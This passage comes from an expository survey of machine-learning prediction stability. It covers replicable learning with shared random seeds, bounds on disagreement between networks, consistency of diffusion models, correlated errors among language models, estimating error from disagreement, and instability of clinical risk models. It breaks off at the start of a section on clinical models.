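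Ganesh and colleagues prove that when two data sets differ in one example, the one whose classes overlap more has the same or lower multiplicity. Suppose a model qualifies if it makes at most 10 errors on 100 training examples, and one data set contains an easy example where the other has a mislabelled one that every good model gets wrong. A model with 10 errors on the other 99 examples qualifies on the first data set but not on the second. The harder data set therefore allows fewer models, which can't produce more conflicting predictions.

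The proof assumes that the same one of the two differing examples has at least as much loss as the other under every qualifying model. This can fail if both examples are near the class boundary. For data sets that differ in more than one example, the result is a conjecture, although the experiments on filling in missing values and on choosing which examples to label show the same trend. In one income data set, changing how missing values were filled in raised multiplicity from 14% to 24%.

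Earlier studies found more multiplicity in noisier tasks, but they set a different cut-off for each task. With a shared cut-off, multiplicity falls as noise increases because fewer models count as good. Lower multiplicity doesn't mean retraining gives more consistent answers, since multiplicity depends on which models exist, not how often training returns each one. A developer who added label noise to reduce multiplicity could easily increase churn, since random labels increased variance in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

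### How to get the same answer from two samples

Estimating a mean is the simplest task for which one can guarantee identical outputs. Suppose two laboratories each use their own sample to estimate the share of a population that has some property. Their averages will be close but almost never equal. Rounding can make them equal, but it can also widen the gap. If the averages are 0.497 and 0.503, and each laboratory reports the midpoint of the interval containing its average (0.4–0.5 or 0.5–0.6), they report 0.45 and 0.55, and the difference grows from 0.006 to 0.1.

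Impagliazzo and colleagues solve this by shifting the grid at random:

1. Each laboratory computes the average of its own sample.
2. Both use the shared seed to draw the same random offset between 0 and w, and divide the range from 0 to 1 into cells of width w, starting from that offset.
3. Each reports the midpoint of the cell that contains its average.

With w = 0.1 and an offset of 0.03, both averages fall in the cell from 0.43 to 0.53, and both laboratories report 0.48. They would report different values only if a cell boundary fell between 0.497 and 0.503, which happens with probability 0.006/0.1, or 6%.

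The laboratories have to share the seed so that they round in the same way. If each drew its own offset, the cells would have different midpoints and the reports would almost never match. The seed also has to be random so that no population consistently fails. A fixed grid with a boundary at 0.5 would fail for a population whose true mean is 0.5, because about half of all sample means would fall on each side of the boundary, however large the samples were.

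#### What it costs

For the rounded average to be within τ of the true mean, the cell width w can't be much more than 2τ. The probability of a mismatch is the gap between the two samples' averages divided by w. That gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so halving the probability of a mismatch takes four times as much data.

Suppose the laboratories want a tolerance of 0.05 with 99% confidence, and want their reports to match 90% of the time. The proof uses a sample size of about 193,000, while the same kind of bound gives 1,060 if the reports don't have to match. The proof's figure is conservative. For a fair coin, by direct calculation, about 3,700 flips are enough for a 90% match, although about 4% of reports would then miss the tolerance instead of 1%.

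However, the growth with 1/ρ² is unavoidable. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that any ρ-replicable method needs at least on the order of 1/(τ²ρ²) examples, even to decide whether a coin's bias is above ½ + τ or below ½ − τ.

More complicated tasks can require many more examples. For one replicable learner that separates two classes with a flat boundary, the sample size sufficient for the guarantee scales as the margin (the gap between the classes) to the power −76/9, so halving the margin multiplies the number of examples by about 350. This is an upper bound, and a better algorithm might need far fewer.

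### What no learner can do

Without a shared seed, there are tasks for which no accurate learner can return the same model most of the time. One such task has only two possible inputs, u and v. Suppose v is always positive, u has a fixed label, and u appears with probability q. If q is 0, the learner never sees u and has to guess its label, and we can choose the label so that this guess is wrong at least half the time. If q is large, an accurate learner labels u correctly almost always. The probability of a correct label changes continuously with q, so at some q it is exactly 50%. For that population, the learner can't return any single model more than half the time.

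Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and Stability in Learning*, extend this to d inputs with any combination of labels, using a multidimensional version of the intermediate value theorem. The best possible guarantee is then that some model appears with probability 1/d. With 200 inputs, every accurate learner has some population for which no model appears more than about 0.5% of the time. There is still a learner that almost always returns one of only d models. With a shared random seed, there is also a learner for the same task that returns identical models 99% of the time.

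Even a shared seed is sometimes not enough for replicability. Hopkins and colleagues cite proofs that no replicable learner exists for thresholds on a line, the task of the threshold learner with inputs between 0 and 1. Yet the shifted grid appears to work there. With 200 examples from the uniform population, two thresholds differ by 0.00375 on average, so rounding them to cells of width 0.05 would make them match more than 92% of the time and add at most 2.5 percentage points of error.

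But replicability has to hold for every population with the same sample size. If nearly all the inputs lie within a millionth of the true boundary, cells of width 0.05 are far too coarse. The right width depends on where the inputs lie, so a learner without that information can't choose it in advance.

In general, a class of models has a replicable learner essentially when its *Littlestone dimension* is finite, as Kalavasis and colleagues explain. This dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best learner when it predicts examples one at a time. For thresholds, the opponent can ask about the middle of the remaining interval and declare the prediction wrong. This works d times with 2^d possible inputs, and indefinitely on a continuous line.

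### What approximate replicability recovers

Learning thresholds replicably becomes possible if the two models only have to agree on most inputs, rather than all of them. Hopkins and colleagues give an approximately replicable learner for thresholds and a general method for converting any ordinary learner into an approximately replicable one.

The basic method runs the ordinary learner about 1/ρ² times, each time on separate data, and estimates, for each input x, the share p(x) of the resulting models that output "yes". Two such estimates from independent samples typically differ by about ρ. Comparing both with the same random cut-off for x therefore gives the same label except with a probability of about ρ. This applies the shifted grid to each input individually. The complete method handles very common inputs separately, which requires additional resources.

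The number of examples needed depends on the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that the class of models can label in every possible way. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and allowing noisy labels, the method needs the following to get within α of the best possible error:

| Guarantee | Examples needed |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy only | d/α² |
| Pointwise replicability | d/(ρ²α²) + 1/(ρ²α⁴) |
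| Identical models, with a shared pool of unlabelled inputs | d²/(ρ²α²) labelled, d/α unlabelled |
| Identical models, without a shared pool | Impossible for some classes, including thresholds |

With a large d and ρ = 0.1, pointwise replicability requires about 100 times as much data as accuracy alone. Hopkins and colleagues prove that this factor of 1/ρ² is necessary. The shared pool makes identical models possible because both runs can use it to learn where the inputs lie. This solves the problem with thresholds but requires another factor of d in data. None of these formulas gives a usable sample size for networks, because a network's VC dimension is usually larger than the number of training examples.

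The relaxed versions still require a shared random seed. Hopkins and colleagues consider learners that make no random choices and get within 5 points of the best error with 99% probability on every population. They prove that, for any class with a VC dimension of 2 or more, every such learner has some population for which two of its models disagree on more than half of the inputs at least 1% of the time. The labels in such populations are presumably close to coin flips, since very different models can then have nearly the same error.

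In a replicable algorithm, the seed fixes where the output is rounded, so small differences between samples usually don't change the output. Ordinary training has no such rounding step, so giving two networks the same seed doesn't provide this protection.

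## When networks trained on different samples agree

Networks trained on independent samples can give nearly the same predictions, even without a shared seed or a rounding step. Eaton and colleagues prove limits on the squared difference between two models' predictions. This guarantee is weaker than replicability, which requires identical models, but it covers familiar kinds of model, not just specially designed ones. In experiments, image generators that had no training images in common also agreed closely.

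### The midpoint identity

The proof compares two models with their average. Let f₁ and f₂ be any two models, let f̄ = (f₁ + f₂)/2 be their average, and let D be their squared disagreement over the population. Writing MSE for mean squared error,

D = 2(MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2·MSE(f̄))

Eaton and colleagues call this the *midpoint identity*. To prove it, write r₁ = f₁ − y and r₂ = f₂ − y for the two models' errors on an example with label y. The label cancels when we subtract, so f₁ − f₂ = r₁ − r₂. For any two numbers,

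(r₁ − r₂)² = 2r₁² + 2r₂² − (r₁ + r₂)²

The average model's error is (r₁ + r₂)/2, so the last term is four times the square of that error. Averaging both sides over the population gives the identity.

Suppose the label is 1 and the models predict 0.9 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, and their average, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09. The right-hand side is 2(0.01 + 0.25 − 0.18) = 0.16, which is the square of the 0.4 gap between the predictions.

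The identity implies that the average model's error is D/4 lower than the mean of the two models' errors. If two models disagree a lot, averaging them removes a lot of error. So if no model of a similar kind could do much better than either of them, they can't disagree much.

This holds for any two functions. When the models are trained on independent samples, the expected value of D is twice the variance.

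### A bound for networks of a given size

Let R(n) be the lowest population error that any network with at most n hidden units can achieve, however its units are connected. The proof covers a common type of unit, which outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise.

The average of two such networks is itself a network with at most 2n hidden units. To build it, place the two networks side by side, give both the same input, and have the output unit add half of each result. Its error therefore can't be lower than R(2n). If each original network has an error of at most R(n) + e, the midpoint identity gives

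D ≤ 2(2(R(n) + e) − 2R(2n)) = 4(R(n) − R(2n) + e)

The networks must therefore disagree little if each performs almost as well as the best network of its size, and the best network of twice that size would perform only slightly better.

Suppose R(n) = R* + n^(−0.3), where R* is the error that remains however large the network is. With a million units, n^(−0.3) is 0.0158, and doubling the size multiplies it by 0.81. R* cancels in the gap R(n) − R(2n), which is 0.0030. The bound is then about 0.012 when e = 0, so the typical difference between the two predictions is at most 0.11.

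In practice, error often falls as a power of network size, and Eaton and colleagues give typical exponents of 0.05 to 0.5 for large networks. Halving the bound takes 4 times as many units with an exponent of 0.5, 10 times as many with 0.3, and about a million times as many with 0.05.

Another guarantee does not assume a power law. If labels lie between 0 and 1, the error can't keep falling by more than some amount α every time the size doubles, because it would eventually become negative. Eaton and colleagues conclude that for some n up to 2^(1/α), doubling the size reduces the best error by at most α. For α = 0.01, this limit is 2^100, or about 10^30 units. A smaller limit follows from the fact that a constant prediction has an error of at most 0.25. At most 25 doublings can then each remove more than 0.01, so some size up to 2^25, about 34 million units, has D ≤ 0.04 when e = 0.

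### What the bound assumes

The number of training examples does not appear in the bound, but a small sample still affects it through e, because a network that fits the peculiarities of its sample has a higher error on the population than the best network of its size.

Least squares shows how much e can matter. In the earlier example with 90 features and 100 examples, label noise of variance s² puts each model's expected error 10s² above the best possible. The average of two linear models is a linear model with the same features, so the size does not need to double and the bound is just 4e, or 40s². The expected disagreement is 20s². All of it comes from the limited sample, and a larger model would not remove it.

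A network can also fall short because training did not find good weights. The theorem assumes near-optimal training and does not show that gradient descent achieves it. Developers also don't usually search over every way of connecting n units, as the definition of R(n) requires. This second problem is easier to avoid because the same proof works for fully connected networks of a fixed depth if n is the width of each layer.

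Eaton and colleagues suggest training models of successively doubled size, measuring their errors on held-out data, and choosing a size at which the error curve is flat. But this curve shows the error reached by training, which may be well above R(n). If larger networks stop improving only because they have too little data, the curve will be flat while e is still large. Neal's experiments suggest this is a realistic concern, since the sampling variance of his networks levelled off as they became wider but did not disappear.

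A more direct check is to train two networks on separate samples and average their predictions. If the predictions typically differ by 0.2, D is 0.04 and the average has an error 0.01 lower than the mean error of the two networks. A network twice the size can compute this average, so it could do at least that much better. Large measured disagreements are consistent with the theorem, but they show that at least one of its conditions fails: the networks are not close to the best for their size, or a larger network could do noticeably better.

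The theorem does not require accurate models. If every label is a fair coin flip, the best prediction is 0.5 for every input, and the lowest possible error is 0.25 for networks of any size. Two well-trained networks would both predict close to 0.5 and so agree, although neither could predict a label better than chance. The simpler argument that two models close to the truth must be close to each other would not help here, because it only limits D to four times the error, which is 1 in this case.

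Two networks' predictions can be close and still fall on opposite sides of the class boundary. Even away from the boundary, an average squared disagreement of 0.012 allows predictions to differ by 0.2 or more on up to 30% of inputs (0.012/0.2²). That average is therefore compatible with churn of 8 to 22%, the range Prastalo and Jablonka measured on their chemistry data.

The bound extends to other losses that are *strongly convex*, meaning they curve upwards by at least some fixed amount μ everywhere. The factor of 4 becomes 8/μ, which equals 4 for squared error because its μ is 2. Cross-entropy is not strongly convex in a classifier's raw scores, because it flattens out as the scores grow.

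### Stacking and boosting

Eaton and colleagues apply the same argument to two ways of combining simpler models. *Stacking* trains k base models, for example on separate parts of the data, and combines their predictions with linear regression. The average of two stacked models is a linear combination of all 2k base models, and each stack's k models are a random half of those. The expected disagreement is therefore at most 4(R̄ₖ − R̄₂ₖ), where R̄ₖ is the average error of the best linear combination of k base models. They also construct cases that come arbitrarily close to this bound, so the factor of 4 cannot be reduced in general.

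Stacked models can agree with far fewer base models than they need to be accurate. Suppose one base model in a million is perfect and the rest have no relation to the labels. If two stacks had 100 base models each, both would almost certainly lack a perfect one. They would give their base models hardly any weight, so their predictions would be similar and equally wrong. With a million base models per stack, exactly one of the two stacks would contain a perfect model about 46% of the time, and their predictions would then be very different.

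*Gradient boosting* adds one simple model at a time, each chosen to correct the errors that remain. After k rounds, the bound on disagreement is

D ≤ 32T²/k + 2(Σ εₜ² + Σ ε′ₜ²)

Here T is the total weight that the best combination of simple models needs, and εₜ and ε′ₜ measure how far each run's choice in round t falls short of the best available one. A limited sample is one cause of such shortfalls.

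The first term shrinks with more rounds, but the second grows unless the choices improve. If T = 1 and every choice falls short by 0.01, the bound falls to a minimum of 0.23 at about 280 rounds, then rises. A variant of boosting that limits the total weight has a bound that depends on the average shortfall instead of the sum, so extra rounds don't make the bound worse.

### Image generators trained on separate photographs

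The most striking examples of agreement come from *diffusion models*, which generate images. Their networks learn to predict a clean image from a copy with random noise added, usually with squared error as the loss. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little of the noise at each step.

In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of these networks on non-overlapping subsets of CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. The subsets contained 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 images. Both networks in a pair then generated images from the same starting noise. This noise is an input to the trained networks, like a test image given to two classifiers, so sharing it does not mean that the two training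 runs shared a random seed.

With up to 100 training images, each network produced near-copies of its own training images, so their outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled particular training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble images in either training set.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured the similarity of two images a and b by their *cosine similarity*, which treats each image as a long list of pixel values:

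cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²)

The similarity between two images equals 1 when one is a brighter or darker copy of the other. As the training subsets grew, the similarity between the two networks' outputs rose, while the similarity between each output and its closest training image fell. Both trends matter because two networks that had memorised similar-looking photographs could also produce similar outputs.

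Kadkhodaie and colleagues conclude that the variance of the learned function falls to zero with enough data. They note that the networks can still be biased, since two networks can agree on the same wrong function. They found such bias in networks trained on artificial images for which they knew roughly what the best denoiser would do. The networks came close to that denoiser but kept some of the noise it would have removed, because they were biased toward wave-like patterns better suited to photographs.

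#### Where small differences remain

Later experiments suggest that "falls to zero" is too strong. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, reproduced the main result and found similar behaviour with two other training objectives. They then started from lightly noised photographs instead of pure noise and compared the directions in which two networks changed the images.

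The directions for two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images were very similar when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, but their cosine similarity was only 0.55 at a standard deviation of 0.001. The differences between the networks' outputs shrank over successive denoising steps when the noise was high and grew when it was low, though the outputs still looked alike.

The figure of 0.55 can occur even when the networks produce similar images. With so little noise, the correct change is tiny, and each network's own errors can determine the direction of the change it makes. Pavlova and Wei also found that denoising barely helped at a noise level of 0.05 and made images worse below that. The networks' corrections do differ, but they are small and neither network makes them well.

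#### Shared averages explain part of the agreement

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, investigated why the networks agree. They trained two kinds of network on two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 small images of faces. The outputs were similar across both sets and both kinds of network, and they were closer to one another than to the nearest training images.

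They compared these outputs with those of a linear denoiser, which uses only the average image and the covariances between pixels. When trained separately on the two sets, the linear denoiser produced almost the same images both times, and these resembled the networks' outputs. Two fair samples of 30,000 faces have nearly the same averages and covariances, so any method that relies heavily on these statistics will give similar results on both.

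To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues split the images so that the two sets had different averages or variances. Networks trained on these sets, which were no longer fair samples of one population, agreed much less. The explanation is incomplete, though. Generated images closer to the linear prediction tended to be more consistent across the two sets, but the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between images.

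The linear denoiser also shows which features of an image depend most on the sample. Suppose images vary along a pattern of pixels with variance λ, and the noise has variance σ². The best linear denoiser keeps a share λ/(λ + σ²) of the noisy image's deviation from the average along that pattern. If a sample overestimates λ by 10%, this share rises from 50% to 52.4% when λ = σ², but by only about 0.1 percentage points when λ is 100 times larger or smaller than σ². Differences between samples therefore matter most for patterns whose variance is close to that of the noise, which are broad features of the face when the noise is high and fine details when it is low.

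Wang and colleagues derive the full variance across samples of n images. Along a pattern with variance λ, it is approximately

κ²/(n − m₂) · λ/(λ + κ)² · h(x)

where h(x) depends on how the noisy input x deviates from the average image, and m₂ is an effective number of patterns that stand out from the noise. The corrected noise level κ is larger than σ² but approaches it as n grows, so with plenty of data the variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/n.

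A limited sample also causes an error that comparing two models would not reveal. On average, the linear denoiser behaves as if the noise variance were κ, so it removes too much fine detail. If κ is twice σ², for example, it keeps a third of a pattern with λ = σ² instead of half. Two denoisers trained on samples of the same size both tend to do this, so their outputs can agree and still be too smooth.

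Wang and colleagues found the same broad patterns of excessive smoothing and uneven disagreement in their deep networks, but the exact formulas hold only for the linear denoiser.

These results are hard to compare with the churn of about 20% that Summers and Dinneen found in ImageNet classifiers, which had far more training data than any of these diffusion models. A tiny change in a network's output can flip a label but is invisible in an image. Denoising also gives the network a target for every pixel, and fresh noise turns each photograph into many training examples. Any of these differences could explain why image generators seem more consistent, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

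### Agreement among language models

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks, using four variations of the prompt. The models included commercial systems and openly available ones with 1 billion to 141 billion weights. They tested the common worries that different models will all reject the same people and that equally accurate models will treat the same person in conflicting ways. They found some support for both, but neither pattern dominated. The models were similar to one another, yet few people were rejected by all of them, and changing the prompt made even a single model's predictions vary.

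Eaton and colleagues say the models in that study agreed much more than they would have if their errors were random, and suggest that their theorem may help explain this. That is possible, but the 50 models are not a good test of it. Developers train language models on overlapping text, often with similar architectures and methods, and some models are modified versions of others, so they can agree because they learned from the same documents.

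The comparison can also overstate the effect of sampling, because the 50 models differ in size, developer and training method, all of which can cause disagreement unrelated to sampling. A cleaner test would be to train the same kind of model on separate random samples of documents from one source. Neither van der Wal and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues did this.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This agreement was related to the models' size and to whether they shared a developer or a base architecture, which fits the idea that models with common components make similar mistakes. But more accurate models also tended to make similar mistakes. Two models trained on entirely separate texts could still choose the same wrong answer if it seemed especially plausible.

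Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the amount of "excess" agreement also depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. The simplest assumption is that models make independent errors on every question. Two models that are each 80% accurate would then agree on 68% of two-option questions. Now suppose half of the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each model has a 60% chance of getting each hard question right. Their overall accuracy is still 80%. Even if their errors on each hard question are independent, they agree on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. The extra 8 points come entirely from the mix of questions, so two models trained on completely separate samples would show them too.

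## Whether disagreement reveals the error rate

Counting how often two models disagree doesn't require labeled test inputs, unlike measuring their error rates. If the disagreement rate matched the error rate, a hospital could check an X-ray classifier on last month's patients without paying radiologists to label the images. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained two classifiers in the same way on samples with no examples in common. They found that the share of test inputs on which the classifiers disagreed was often close to the error rate of either one, which they call the *agreement property*.

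### Why a match is surprising

Two classifiers with the same error rate e can disagree on anything from none of the inputs to 2e of them, depending on how far their mistakes overlap. With two classes, exactly one classifier is wrong wherever they disagree, so

e = (share of inputs that both get wrong) + ½ (disagreement rate)

Disagreement equals error only if each classifier shares exactly half of its mistakes with the other. The definition of a fair sample does not require this.

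Agreement and accuracy can differ even more when there are more classes. Nakkiran and Bansal give the example of two classifiers that are each right half the time on a ten-class task. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, they would agree on only about 28% of inputs. If their mistakes were strongly correlated, they would agree on far more than 50%. In the experiments, agreement was close to accuracy.

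Nakkiran and Bansal trained pairs of 18-layer image networks (ResNet18) on separate subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 25,000 images in each subset. They generally trained the networks until they fitted every training label. Agreement between the two networks in a pair followed accuracy closely as the subset size changed, even when the networks were often wrong. Agreement also roughly followed accuracy for single decision trees on 92 smaller tasks, and for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples.

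### Networks that share a sample

Networks trained on the same examples should agree more, because they have seen the same evidence. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that they do, but not by much. The figures below are averages over 100 ResNet18 networks in each condition, each trained on 10,000 images:

| What differs between the networks | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
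| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Order of the images | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

Networks trained on different images disagreed at a rate within two percentage points of their error rate. When the training images were the same, disagreement was below the error rate by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 points on CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues use the term *generalisation disagreement equality* for a match between expected disagreement and expected error, whether the networks differ in their training data, their random seeds or both.

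The CIFAR-10 figures also allow rough sample-only and combined comparisons, which the fixed-data experiments could not provide. Churn at an input equals the total variance of the predicted label when each class is coded as 0 or 1, so the earlier formulas for splitting variance apply. By those formulas, about 4 points of the 34.8% come from the sample alone, almost none from the initial weights alone, and about 31 from the interaction. Starting two networks from the same weights hardly makes them more alike if they train on different images.

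Jiang and colleagues also tested whether disagreement reflects smaller differences in accuracy. They varied the width of the network, the step size, the batch size, the penalty on large weights, and whether training used randomly altered copies of the images. Disagreement generally explained over 85% of the variation in test error. That figure fell to around 70% when they analyzed networks trained with and without altered images separately, so part of the close fit came from the large difference between those two groups.

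The match was worse for simple networks trained on all of MNIST, but it returned when Jiang and colleagues used only 2,000 training examples.

### The argument from calibration

Jiang and colleagues prove that the equality follows from a form of *calibration*, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The relevant probability here is the share of retrained models that choose a class, not the confidence that any one network reports. For a task with two classes, the argument is as follows:

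1. Group together all the inputs for which a share p of retrained models says "yes".
2. Two independently retrained models disagree on an input in this group with probability 2p(1 − p).
3. Assume calibration: the correct answer is "yes" for a share p of the inputs in the group.
4. A model is wrong with probability 1 − p on the "yes" inputs and with probability p on the "no" inputs. Its average error in the group is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, which is also 2p(1 − p).
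5. Error and disagreement match in every group, so they match over the whole population.

Step 3 is the only substantial assumption. If it holds, the correct label is distributed like the answer of one more retrained model, so on average a model disagrees with the correct label as often as it disagrees with another model. With more than two classes, calibration only has to hold when the classes are pooled. That is, across all cases where some class receives a share q of the votes, that class must be correct a share q of the time.

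Disagreement matches error on average over a group of inputs, but not on each input. In a calibrated group with p = 0.9, disagreement is 18% on every input. The error is 10% on inputs whose correct answer is "yes" and 90% on the others, which averages to 18% over the group. Nakkiran and Bansal measured this effect with a kernel method trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Overall agreement was within 0.8 points of accuracy, but on individual images the two differed by an average of 13.3 points. Disagreement on a single X-ray therefore does not give the probability that the X-ray was misread.

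#### Why calibration might hold

The simplest case is a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. If that example is similar enough to the test input, its label is like a fresh draw from the distribution that produced the test input's own label. Two such classifiers trained on separate samples therefore differ from each other about as often as either differs from the test input's label. Nakkiran and Bansal prove the agreement property for this classifier under an assumption about how the nearest examples are distributed.

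They also found that networks can behave in a similar way. They labelled the CIFAR-10 images as animals or objects, but mislabelled 30% of the cats as objects. A network trained to fit all these labels then classified about 30% of the test cats as objects, while its classifications of other animals were mostly unaffected. It reproduced the frequency of the wrong label among cats instead of always giving them the more common label.

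This explanation also suggests that disagreement should no longer match error when models are combined. Suppose every retrained model independently calls a cat an object 30% of the time, and the test labels are wrong about cats at the same rate, also independently. Two models then disagree on 42% of cats, and each is wrong on 42%. A majority vote of many models would almost always answer "animal", so two such votes would hardly ever disagree, but each would still be wrong on 30%. Nakkiran and Bansal observed that combined models do behave more like the best possible classifier than like their individual members.

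### What happens without calibration

Suppose 90% of retrained models say "yes" on each input in a group, but "yes" is correct for only 70% of the inputs. Two randomly chosen models disagree at a rate of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. The average error rate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 34%, nearly twice as high.

In general, if the true frequency of "yes" is t,

error − disagreement = (2p − 1)(p − t)

Disagreement underestimates error when the models are more unanimous than the labels justify. If they all give the same answer, disagreement is zero whatever the error. When the models are less unanimous than they should be, disagreement overestimates error. With p = 0.7 and t = 0.9, for example, disagreement is 42% and error is 34%. Disagreement also overestimates error for the threshold learner. Its mean disagreement is one and a half times its mean error, because retrained learners disagree on inputs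 near the boundary even though every input has one correct label.

Average error and average disagreement can match even when the models aren't calibrated, since overestimates in some groups can cancel underestimates in others, and Jiang and colleagues construct an example. They also prove that the gap between the two averages can't exceed a particular measure of calibration error, but this limit is loose. For CIFAR-10 networks that differed in both data and initial weights, the gap was 1.2 points and the limit was 4.4.

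Calibration often fails when the test population differs from the training population. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of subject. Both networks in each pair started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the same images, all in one style.

| Training images | Test images | Error | Disagreement |
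| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartoons | Paintings | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Paintings | Sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

The disagreement rate was about 25% in two cases, but the error was 25.6% in one and 71.8% in the other, so someone without labels could not have told them apart. The shared starting weights probably made both networks rely on the same features, which worked for photographs but not for drawings. Shared weights are not the only cause of the gap between error and disagreement, since networks that started from random weights and trained on cartoons were wrong on 69.1% of paintings but disagreed on only 41.9%.

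### Kirsch and Gal's objection

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. It is meant to estimate error without labels, but the theorem requires calibration on the population of interest, and checking calibration requires labels from that population. With those labels, one could measure the error directly. About 1,700 labelled examples are enough to measure an error rate of 22% to within about two points.

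They also argue that the theorem explains less than it seems to. The expected disagreement rate is the error rate one would calculate by treating the models' vote shares as the true class probabilities. Calibration means that these shares are right on average, so the equality between expected disagreement and error follows almost immediately. The theorem does not explain why trained networks should be calibrated.

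One could avoid the circularity by assuming that calibration carries over from data that already have labels. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They started with the test images on which the networks disagreed least and gradually added images with more disagreement. Calibration worsened as they added images, both on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which also includes images from another source, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10.

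Jiang and colleagues accept the central point. In the final version of their paper, they state that users who don't already know that calibration holds would need labelled data to check it, which would defeat the purpose. According to Kirsch and Gal, Jiang and colleagues added this caveat after reviewing a draft of the objection. They still suggest that users can probably assume calibration when the test data come from the training population.

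Kirsch and Gal's experiment only partly undermines that suggestion. Although calibration worsened, test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between them levelled off. The relationship therefore seems real, but the calibration measures don't explain it well. A laboratory could reasonably check it once on labelled data and then use disagreement to compare later versions of a similar model on the same population. It would have much less reason to trust disagreement after the population changed, when a warning would be most useful.

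### The chemistry data sets

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) did not design their study to compare churn with error, but their figures allow the comparison on smaller, non-image data sets. The error rate, calculated as 100% minus their reported accuracy, is 22.1% on both BACE and AMES, while churn is 16.1% on BACE and 15.2% on AMES. Across all nine data sets, churn is between 52 and 77% of the error rate. Data sets with more errors tend to have more churn, but treating churn as the error rate would make every model look more accurate than it is.

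Part of the gap may come from the bootstrap. Nakkiran and Bansal used samples with no examples in common, whereas two bootstrap samples share about 40% of their pool, which should make the networks' mistakes more alike. In the CIFAR experiments, training both networks on the same images instead of different ones lowered the ratio of disagreement to error by 12% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on CIFAR-100. If the effect were roughly as large for the chemistry networks, even correcting for complete overlap would raise churn only to about 19% on BACE and 18% on AMES, below the error of 22.1%.

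This correction is only a guess, because molecules and small networks may respond differently to shared data. The BACE figure also varies with the split between training and test molecules. The rest of the gap could come from mistakes that nearly every retrained network repeats, perhaps because the chemical fingerprint omits something relevant. Testing this would require training networks on separate samples and measuring both error and churn on the same test molecules.

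The figures show how often two networks make the same mistake. On BACE, both are wrong on 22.1 − 16.1/2, or about 14%, of molecules. They agree on 83.9% of molecules, so about one in six of their shared answers is wrong. The proportion on AMES is almost the same. A chemist who kept only the answers on which two networks agreed would reduce the error rate from 22% to about 17%, but could not find the remaining mistakes by comparing the two networks.

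## What unstable predictions mean for the individuals concerned

Someone scored by a model usually sees one answer and cannot tell whether a retrained model would have given a different one. Most research on this problem concerns medical risk scores and models that make predictions about crime, credit or income.

### Risk scores in medicine

A *clinical prediction model* estimates a patient's risk of an outcome, such as death within 30 days, from measurements such as age and blood pressure. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) distinguish four levels at which such a model can be stable: the average risk in the population, the distribution of risks, the risks of subgroups, and the risk of an individual.

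They illustrate these levels with a simulated population in which half the people have the outcome and only one of 11 measurements affects the risk. They trained 1,000 logistic regression models, each on a fresh sample of 100 people. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability. The models also used a *lasso* penalty, which sets some weights to exactly zero. In 95% of the models, the average predicted risk was between 0.42 and 0.58. The average for one low-risk subgroup was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. For one person with a true risk of about 0.5, the predictions ranged from 0.14 to 0.85.

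Riley and Collins recommend a sample of at least 385 people for estimating the average risk in this case, but with samples of that size, the risk predicted for an individual still varied widely from sample to sample. Even with samples of 5,000, predictions for someone with a true risk of 0.5 could be off by about 0.1.

#### Reading an instability plot

Real developers have only one sample, so Riley and Collins propose a bootstrap check:

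1. Record the original model's prediction for each person in the training data.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size and repeat the whole model-building procedure on it, including any automatic choice of inputs or settings.
3. Use the new model to predict the risks of the original people.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are at least 200 new models.

An *instability plot* shows the original prediction on the horizontal axis and the new predictions on the vertical axis. If the model were perfectly stable, every point would lie on the diagonal. Riley and Collins made such a plot for a logistic regression trained on 300 heart-attack patients, 21 of whom died within 30 days. At an original risk of 0.5, the new predictions range from 0.1 to 0.8, so the same patient could appear to be at low or high risk.

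Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, compared a model trained on 500 of these patients with one trained on the full data set:

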